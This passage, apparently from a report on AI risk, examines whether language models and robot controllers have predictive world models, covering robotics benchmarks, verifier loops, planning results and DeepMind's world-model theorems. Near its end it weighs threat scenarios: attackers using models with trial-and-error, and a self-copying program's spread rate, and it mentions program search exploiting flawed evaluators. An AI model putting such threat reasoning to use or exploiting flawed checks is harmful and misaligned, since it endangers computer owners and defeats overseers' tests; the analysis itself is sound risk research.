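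Teaching a controller how words relate to movements seems to help. *LA4VLA* (2026) compares controllers that had the same final training, some of which were first trained to predict movements from instructions without seeing camera images. Those with the extra training did consistently better. But that training used robot movements, so the result doesn't measure the value of ordinary text.

### Robot training can overwrite earlier knowledge

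Such failures happen partly because training on robot recordings changes the weights that hold what the model learned from text and images. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL scored 88.87 per cent on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture. After training on robot recordings alone, it scored 0.04 per cent. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise the objects.

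*Actions as Language* (2025) describes mixing ordinary images and text into the robot training as the most common effective remedy, but an equal mixture did not prevent the decline in *TwinBrainVLA*.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted table is

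*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. *Actions as Language* combines LoRA with describing the robot's movements in words, so that the new data look more like the old. This avoided the large drop that often follows full retraining, according to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

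π0.7 protects its language model in a different way. The action expert can read the language model's activity, but the action expert's errors don't change the language model's weights. The language model learns about movement separately, by predicting actions coded as tokens.

### Choosing an object and handling it

Developers can also skip robot training and have a general-purpose model send commands to conventional control software. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tasks. The model used camera images and depth readings to choose where the robot's hand should go, and the software calculated how to move the joints. The table compares the four with the leading robot-trained controllers on the same benchmark. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for partly completed tasks.

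| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 83 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 78 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86 | 69 | 39 |
| Paimon (robot-trained) | 90 | 68 | 66 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot-trained) | 89 | 74 | 64 |
| DM0.5 (robot-trained) | 84 | 61 | 64 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (robot-trained) | 82 | 47 | 63 |

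The instruction tasks require picking an object by its colour, size, number or everyday use. Three of the general models beat every robot-trained controller in the table at these tasks and at spatial reasoning, which is hard to explain if the models' words have no connection to things. All four general models did worse at manipulation. Each model had only one run per case. The robot-trained controllers also kept their own training and settings, so some of the controllers' advantage may come from having practised similar tasks.

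Sol scored 100 for stacking blocks, but all four general models scored zero for stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. They presumably understood "stack" equally well in both tasks. In separate trials, Astra could not line up an Ethernet plug with its socket. When it tried to put a coin through a slot, the coin landed flat on the lid of the box, and Astra repeatedly failed to pick it up.

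Bad camera images hurt Sol much more than Opus. When the researchers added noise to the images, dropped frames and covered lenses, Sol's score for following instructions fell from 96 to 18, while Opus's fell from 97 to 76.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also found that results depend on the software between the model and the motors. Language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Huang and colleagues had more success with direct joint control. Astra completed eight of ten simple pick-up tasks that way, compared with nine when the software handled the joints. However, Anthropic's tests included balancing a pendulum and keeping legged robots upright, which leave no time to think, whereas Astra took an average of 32.5 minutes per pick-up task with the software's help.

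Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. In its Gemini Robotics 2 family, released in July 2026, a reasoning model called ER 2 plans the steps and passes them to a vision-language-action model. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in the company's own tests, a humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Both tasks require knowing what a bulb is, but only screwing it in requires lining up the thread. The robot closed a zip-lock bag in 40 per cent of attempts. The percentages reported for this hand are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts per task.

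ER 2 identified the moment to stop or complete an action 91.3 per cent of the time. When it had to judge which fifth of a task the robot had reached, it was right only 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Google DeepMind announced a successor on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind, with better dexterity and reliability, though this is again the developer's own description.

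### No world model, or too little practice?

In his slides, LeCun connects robots' weak dexterity with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things easy for humans are difficult for AI and vice versa. In his view, the robots are clumsy because their models cannot predict what happens in the physical world. Many roboticists instead blame a shortage of recordings. According to the title of a 2025 *Science Robotics* article, listed in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), "good old-fashioned engineering" can close a "100,000-year" data gap.

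Several results favour the second explanation. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a type of robot that its training data had never shown folding laundry, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts by remote control. The operators certainly had a model of the physical world, so the arms and the remote controls must have limited their performance. Astra failed to fold a towel on a real robot until Huang and colleagues gave it readings from a depth sensor. In their simulated pick-up tasks, withholding the gripper's dimensions cut Astra's success rate from nine in ten to seven in ten.

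He and colleagues tested what kind of information helps. They had Astra press a lift button with a simulated robot, three times under each of ten conditions, and it succeeded in all 30 trials. With only basic controls, it took 1,025 seconds on average. A description of the robot's body in ordinary language didn't make it faster (1,160 seconds), but files with the exact geometry and camera positions reduced the time to 437 seconds. Recordings of an earlier success, with images and movements, reduced the time to 321 seconds. The geometry files consisted partly of text, so text can guide a robot's movements if it is precise enough. In 12 trials on a real robot, the files from the simulation roughly halved the time, although the robot only had to touch the button, which was too stiff to press reliably.

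Other failures seem to fit LeCun's explanation better. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a limited understanding of how objects can be held and used. Astra gripped a pot badly when told to hold it. When the instructions explained how to grasp it, the same robot took it by the handles and held it more steadily. The robot therefore had the hardware and motor skill for the better grip, but Astra had failed to predict the result of an action, namely which grip would hold.

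The two explanations are partly compatible, since a model of contact could obviously be learned from recordings of robots touching things. People seldom write down how hard to squeeze a glass. The robot-trained controllers' lead in manipulation suggests that such practice supplies at least some of what is missing, which counts against premise 4. LeCun can still object that they need too much of it. In his slides, he asks why agents require "enormous numbers of examples" when a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours. The version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot itself can now adapt to a new body with as few as 200 examples, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, though these come on top of its earlier training.

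### Robots in homes in late 2026

NEO, a $20,000 robot from 1X, is one of the first humanoids sold for housework. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout, and it completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X's chief executive said NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes a robot that can open a door by itself but probably can't manage a task that takes more than 30 seconds.

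By July 2026 NEO had hands with touch sensors and force control, but Vargas wrote in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. On 25 October the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale but still controlled by an operator in a headset. The robot's body cannot be the only obstacle, since operators can do chores with it.

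Robots do better in workplaces where they repeat one job. Physical Intelligence says its model π0.6 ran a laundry robot at a cleaning business without human control 92 per cent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In October 2026 the company opened its models to outside developers, who can upload recordings from their own robots to train the models further.

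## Can external planners, simulators and verifiers fill the gap?

Robot-trained controllers supply handling skills that a general language model lacks, and ordinary programs can supply other abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus its harness, the program that runs it. The harness can include a simulator, a planner or a verifier (a program that checks whether an output is correct). If one of these does the predicting, we can infer little about the whole system from premise 1.

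### Proposing and checking

The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati is a prominent critic of claims that language models can plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that these models can neither plan alone nor check their own plans, but that their guesses are useful. The LLM-Modulo framework puts the guessing in a loop:

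1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. The system translates the plan into the notation that the verifier needs, often with the model's help.
3. The verifier goes through the plan step by step, using a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes.
4. If the plan works, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller turns the errors into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

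Suppose the robot in the four-room building is in the kitchen and has to reach the lab. The model proposes "east", since the lab lies east of the kitchen. The verifier looks this up in the move table, finds that the robot would stay where it is, and reports an error. The model then proposes "north, east, south", which leads through the post room and the office to the lab, and the verifier accepts this plan.

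The verifier can catch the mistake only because it contains the move table, which is a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. Kambhampati's position therefore fits premise 2 but conflicts with premise 4. As long as the formal description is right, the loop never returns a bad plan, though it may return none if the model doesn't generate a good one.

Early models could not replace an external verifier. GPT-4 solved fewer graph-colouring puzzles when it checked its own answers than when it gave only one answer, because it discarded correct answers. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without an outside check.

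### PlanBench, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3

Kambhampati's group created the benchmark PlanBench in 2022. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, where the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but gives the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was a very large improvement over earlier models, but they judged the benchmark far from solved.

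The table combines results from Kambhampati and colleagues, from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), and from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 35% | 0.2% |
| Early language model with verifier, up to 15 rounds | 82% | about 10% |
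| o1-preview alone | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | – | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 with external planner | – | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | – | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with external planner | – | 97% |

In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the language model writes the formal description and a conventional planner finds the plan. Across four PlanBench domains, this raised GPT-5.4's scores from 7–49 per cent to 90–100 per cent. But the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent on its own, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect how the researchers ran it more than what it can do. The results are also somewhat uncertain because a language model judged the answers.

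A verifier helps most when the model is nearly good enough. On Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24 per cent alone and 98 per cent after seven rounds with a verifier. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the same set-up raised the score from 13 to only 44 per cent. A verifier also can't establish that a problem has no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it recognised 27 of them and produced a full plan for 54. A verifier would have rejected all 54 plans and prompted another attempt each time.

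The strongest evidence about models without tools comes from a harder test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A verifier checked only the models' final answers. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner in the test. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. It often recognised four of the domains anyway, but in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the original names.

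This overturns the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for puzzles with complete written rules. Some of the plans ran to hundreds of steps, and each step had to be legal given the steps before it. The conventional planners usually needed only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models used vastly more computing power. The prompt contained the rules, so the test does not show whether the models could have worked them out.

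### What repeated guessing can and can't do

Suppose that a model proposes a correct answer 10 per cent of the time and that a perfect checker examines every proposal. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 is correct is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

An unreliable proposer thus becomes a fairly reliable system. As with voting on moves in the Towers of Hanoi, this depends on the tries being independent. If the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, 30 tries are no better than one. Something like this probably happened in the early tests on Mystery Blocksworld, where 15 rounds with a verifier raised the success rate to only about 10 per cent.

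Now let the checker make mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct proposal but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is correct, the chance that the first accepted proposal is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, 69 per cent of accepted answers are correct. Further tries won't raise this share, because the system stops at the first answer that passes, but a better model will. If *p* rises to 0.5, the share rises to 95 per cent.

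The same formula covers mistakes that cannot be undone, if *f* is now the chance that a wrong attempt does permanent damage. Suppose an agent tries things out directly and succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts. If *f* is 0.05, it has a 69 per cent chance of succeeding before it does any permanent damage. If every wrong attempt does permanent damage, its chance is 10 per cent, however many tries it gets. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. But Valmeekam and colleagues' verifier checked each plan before anyone carried it out, so if o1-preview's plan pushed a box into a corner, the model could still write another.

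### Searching for proofs and programs

Mathematics has the most dependable checkers. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows by permitted rules, so a model can propose thousands of wrong steps without any of them ending up in an accepted proof. The theorem must still be translated correctly, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated one. Kambhampati and colleagues consider AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic program for geometry, related to their framework. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a newer AlphaGeometry had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores for models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

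Program search replaces the yes-or-no check with a score. In FunSearch, another related system that Kambhampati and colleagues name, a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works on larger programs. It keeps a collection of promising programs, uses language models to alter them, scores the results and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. Because partial progress raises the score, the search can reach programs that no model would have written in one attempt. But somebody has to write the evaluator, and if it has a flaw, the search will favor programs that exploit the flaw.

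### Models that write their own simulators

A verifier for a new environment needs a description of that environment, and a language model can write one as a program. WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, wrote a Python model of its environment and revised it when it disagreed with what the agent had observed. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe a version for games:

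1. The agent plays a few games with random moves and records them.
2. The language model reads the rules and the records, and writes functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position and detect the end of the game.
3. Automatic tests compare these functions with the records, and the model corrects the program until it passes or runs out of attempts.
4. A conventional search procedure tries out sequences of moves in the program and picks the most promising move.

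If a language model writes a game's rules as a program, a search algorithm can use that program to look ahead, so the model only has to get the rules right. In nine of ten games, four of them newly invented, this approach did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. A language model that acts as its own simulator has to predict every result afresh. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that a program's predictions, by contrast, are reproducible and open to inspection.

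External simulators can also be wrong in the same way every time. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a board game with a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A program that omitted the rule could pass every test on random games. It was also right about at least 98 per cent of the positions examined by a planner that used it. Yet that planner scored only 40 per cent against an opponent that used the true rules, when an even match would give about 50.

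If the tests consist of *N* random games, a rule comes up in a share *r* of such games, and omitting it costs *c* in the success rate, the expected harm from a missed rule is

*c*(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

With *r* = 0.025, the chance of missing the rule is 60 per cent after 20 games and 8 per cent after 100. For a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games, the chance is still 90 per cent after 100. Showing the model more examples did not lead it to infer the missing rule. Better tests did help in another small game, which Aguilar Martín designed to expose the problem. A faulty program passed more than 8,000 checks, but replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner revealed the error.

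Programs can also keep track of visual scenes. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes a program that determines how a scene changes, and a video model turns the result into pictures. This addresses the drift in video generators, but the scene follows the agent's rules, which may differ from those of the real world.

### Acting and reading the result

An agent can often do without a simulator by acting, observing the real result and revising its next step, as Brooks's robots did. The ARC-AGI-3 games allow a direct comparison between this approach and using a simulator.

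In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a simulator of each game, check it against past observations and plan in it before acting. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov (2026) compared four simpler agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* to find out which parts mattered. One only had to keep written notes about the game, though it could also run short programs. The agent with the most requirements had to maintain a full simulator, simplify it regularly and check that it reproduced every recorded screen.

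The agent with the checked simulator always scored highest, but its lead over the agent with notes was only 2 to 13 points. A stronger model made a bigger difference. The agent with notes scored 34 with GPT-5.4 and 73 with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it completed every level and used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Requiring a simulator without the checks lowered the score in three of four comparisons.

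These results come from one attempt at each public game, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 Sol on those games. The games also let an agent restart a level it has ruined, and the only penalty is the extra actions it takes.

### Beyond code and mathematics

Software development comes close to meeting these conditions, because an agent can run tests in seconds and restore an earlier version of a file. But some wrong answers still pass the checks. Chen, Wang and Qu report that a substantial share of the apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, are due to weak tests or to answers that leaked into the training data.

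Checking gets harder as a task moves away from formal rules. With a verifier, o1-preview's success at planning trips within a budget and other stated limits rose from 10 to 65 per cent. A program can add up the hotel bills, but it can't establish whether a negotiator will accept an offer or a crowd will stay calm. Kambhampati and colleagues allow language models to judge matters such as style and preference, but with no guarantee that the judgements are correct. An agent that relies on a physical simulator inherits its errors, and testing actions on real objects can break them. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises PlanBench for testing plans without carrying them out, so a high score there is weak evidence of how an agent would perform when it must discover the facts as it goes.

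### Does this vindicate the sceptics?

Sceptics can fairly say that many of these systems work because someone added what the model lacked. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that the model supplies guesses and the external verifier is responsible for their correctness. That described GPT-4 on PlanBench well. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly, since that model, without outside help, solved more competition tasks than the best conventional planner. A sceptic might correctly reply that a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length is no longer the bare text predictor of premise 1, but this concedes premise 4 for such puzzles.

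If a model with a verifier can find a working plan, the model's inability to find it alone offers no protection. A model's poor planning is reassuring only where nobody has a good verifier and mistakes have serious consequences, conditions that hold in much of physical and social life. Even Kambhampati and colleagues do not find the gap reassuring, writing that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

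They also set a higher standard than an agent must meet to cause harm. They value a verifier because it guarantees that a plan is correct, which a space agency needs when planning a mission. An attacker trying passwords or software exploits doesn't need a guarantee, because the target computer's response shows whether an attempt has worked. Twenty-nine failures matter little to the attacker unless one of them sets off an alarm.

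## Does dangerous goal pursuit require a predictive world model?

An external planner can look ahead only because someone has given it a model of the environment. According to premise 2, robust goal pursuit always needs such a model, wherever the model is located and however the agent got it. People long argued about this premise using examples of insects and simple robots. Since 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems relevant to it.

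### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned, at least approximately, its environment's transition function P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition function never changes, and that the agent always knows which state it is in.

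In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the depth *n*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance of finding an engineer.

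The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that this holds for every goal up to depth *n*. An observer who sees which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with

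|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the error is at most about 0.10 when *n* is 50 and δ is 0.04, and at most about 0.03 when *n* is 1,000 and δ is 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees more accurate knowledge of the environment for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on very long goals than for a nearly perfect agent on shorter ones.

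### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof relies on either-or goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose that the door from the office to the lab in the four-room building opens nine times in ten, and that an observer wants to find this out just by watching the robot choose. The observer offers two alternatives:

- move south first, then try the door ten times and get through at most *k* times;
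- move north first, then try the door ten times and get through more than *k* times.

The robot's first move commits it to one of the two alternatives. If *k* is 8, the first alternative has a 26 per cent chance of success and the second 74 per cent, so a competent robot moves north. If *k* is 9, the chances are 65 and 35 per cent, and it moves south. The robot switches at 9, so the observer estimates the probability as 9/10. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 would have to switch there, because the worse alternative's chance of success is always less than 60 per cent of the better one's. This goal has a depth of 21, one for the first move and two for each of the ten tries. More tries would give a finer estimate.

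An agent with only immediate goals doesn't have to learn as much. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, an observer can't use its choices to put any limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

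Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and gave them either-or goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with an explicit transition model learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it didn't test whether an agent built without a model will develop one.

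### A theorem for both sides

Sceptics can use the theorem as it stands. An agent without a model of its environment can't be competent across a wide range of multi-step goals there, so if language models have no such model, they will fail at some of these goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning a model is unavoidable, and they count this in favour of designs with an explicit one, such as LeCun's.

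Defenders of language models can also use the proof, because it makes no assumptions about training or architecture. An agent that is competent across the range the proof requires contains a world model, even if it was trained only to predict text. A sceptic who accepts that an agent is generally competent in some environment must also accept that it has a model of that environment. The dispute about premise 1 then becomes one about how competent the agents are, which is easier to test.

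An agent's failures are weak evidence that it has no world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate model and still plan badly, in which case their method can underestimate the model's accuracy. This may also apply to the agents in Task2Quiz, which answered questions about their surroundings better than they completed tasks there.

Few experiments on language-model agents meet the theorem's conditions. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 does not, because each level has one goal and the theorem requires competence at many goals in the same environment. A suitable test would give the agent hundreds of different tasks in one environment, such as a company's file server. Some of the tasks would require it to choose between two risky courses of action.

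### Gaps in the theorem

For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound allows an error of about 0.02 at *n* = 50 and δ = 0.04, so an agent could be highly competent by this standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. Only longer goals or lower failure rates would require a more accurate estimate. An agent's good record on ordinary tasks therefore gives little reassurance about rare disasters.

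The goals also have no deadlines. A robot that moves through the four rooms at random will, with probability 1, eventually reach the lab and visit any list of rooms in any order. It is therefore a perfect agent for all such goals, even though it has no map. The theorem shows that an agent needs to know the odds when its choices depend on them. Deadlines would presumably make a map more valuable, since a robot moving at random would miss them, but the proof doesn't cover deadlines.

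Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. The agent may never use that information to look ahead. A bundle of heuristics that handled all the either-or goals correctly would also meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't distinguish planning from a very good set of habits. This may not matter much for danger, since people have to deal with the agent's behaviour however it is produced.

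Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The guarantee is also weaker, and the maximum error in the first example rises from about 0.10 to about 0.18.

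Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures can occur. His version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose the robot would rather bet on getting through the lab door 21 times in a row than on failing once, but switches to betting on one failure if the run must be 22. If the robot is optimal, the door opens with a probability between 0.897 and 0.901.

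The other assumption was that the agent always knows its state. Cifuentes proved that the result holds without this assumption, even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because his goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It can also move at random after its first choice, because nothing penalizes delay. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, and that it fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An agent that sees only a blank screen needs no knowledge of the world to satisfy goals about what is on the screen. This exception could be important because developers often reward language-model agents for results that a program can observe, such as passing tests.

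No version of the theorem covers a world where the rules change or opponents learn. The paper that proved the original version predicts that agents would need at least as much knowledge there, but does not prove it.

### Adapting to changed conditions

"Robust" in premise 2 refers to changed conditions as well as new goals, and an earlier theorem covers changed conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that knows what has changed in its environment but cannot practise under the new conditions. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment and must make good decisions at once, without trying things out on them.

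They proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions reveal the complete causal structure behind the outcome, meaning which variables influence which and with what probabilities. If its decisions are nearly optimal, an observer can recover an approximate version, which becomes more accurate as the decisions improve. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities are very finely balanced.

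Here too, the observer looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a drug leaves 20 per cent of patients with a fever, and that the observer doesn't know this figure but the doctor does. The observer says that a share *q* of the patients, chosen by lot, received a vaccine that always causes a fever, and that the rest received the drug. The doctor has to guess whether a given patient has a fever. "Yes" is the better guess once

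*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which happens when *q* passes 0.375. By raising *q* until the doctor's guess changes, the observer can work out the effect of the drug.

An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to changed conditions than to pursue new goals. It can plan for storms by watching for a falling barometer without knowing which causes which, but it needs that causal knowledge if somebody tampers with the barometer. Richens and colleagues show in their later paper that a transition function generally doesn't determine the causal relations between variables that change together.

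Sceptics can also use this theorem to make an argument about training data. If the data don't determine what causes what, no training method can produce an agent that adapts to all of these changes. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem. Pearl raised the same difficulty, and the replies to him apply here too.

However, the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and forecasts, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend it. It also requires good decisions after changes to every relevant variable. The 2025 theorem covers agents that act, but only in a world that stays the same. Each theorem proves part of premise 2, but nobody has yet proved it for an agent that acts in a world that keeps changing, as the premise requires.

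### Regulators and robots without models

Both theorems improve on a famous older one. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." More than 1,700 later works cite it, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. If the title were accurate, the paper would have settled premise 2.

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved, roughly, that the simplest such regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, and they called this pattern of responses a model. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that theirs "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematical paper. The regulator can respond the same way to every state. For example, a tap that is always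 open keeps a bath full to the rim. Because the water level is predictable, the tap counts as a good regulator and a model of the bath, even though the bath overflows.

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a second stage. The regulator first receives data about the system and must select what to store before it receives one of many possible tasks. If every difference in what the data imply about the system matters for at least one task, the regulator has to store everything the data imply about it. As in the DeepMind theorems, the variety of tasks makes a model necessary.

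Simple machines can often perform a single task without a predictive world model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the cart steers left, towards the lamp. The cart can follow a moving lamp, but if a wall is in the way, it keeps pushing against the wall. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) cites Braitenberg's machines among many that perform tasks with "apparently no model in sight".

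They then proved that an observer can nevertheless always describe a successful regulator as having beliefs. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can treat each of its states as a belief about which conditions the room might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently as new readings arrive. But Virgo and colleagues stress that the description comes from the observer, and that the belief may be as empty as "anything is possible". Because the theorem allows such descriptions, it applies to all good regulators but reveals little about any one of them, so it gives little support to either side of the dispute.

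Rodney Brooks made the opposite claim to Conant and Ashby's. His 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation* argued that intelligent behaviour, in robots and in general, does not require an internal model of the world. The early Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company he co-founded, somewhat fits this view. It cleaned floors by bouncing off obstacles and following walls, without drawing a map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained without an explicit model have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks, which also fits Brooks's view, but they add that such agents may have formed implicit models.

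Brooks's method works as long as an agent can look again in time to correct a mistake. A Roomba that takes a wrong turn loses only a few seconds. The theorem's either-or goals rule this out, because the robot has to commit itself before it can see how the door behaves. So premise 2 holds best where an early choice closes off later ones, and least well where an agent can try, look and try again. Much work on a computer allows this kind of retrying until the agent deletes something or sends a message.

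### Harm without foresight

Premise 3 holds that only a system that pursues goals robustly is dangerous. A homing missile casts doubt on both premises. Many missiles steer by proportional navigation, which means they turn at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and target will collide. By following this rule, a missile can pursue one harmful goal, hitting an aircraft that swerves to escape, without a model that predicts where the aircraft will go.

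People supplied the foresight when they designed the missile and chose its target, and they would also supply it in many misuses of a language model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, so it does not apply to a system that is good at only one step of an attack. The attacker can do the rest of the planning. The danger then depends on whether the person and the system together can pursue the goal.

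Programs that copy themselves can do harm with even less. Suppose that each copy of such a program tries 1,000 random addresses an hour, that one address in 10,000 belongs to a vulnerable computer, and that a copy survives for a day. Each copy then produces

1,000 × 24 / 10,000 = 2.4

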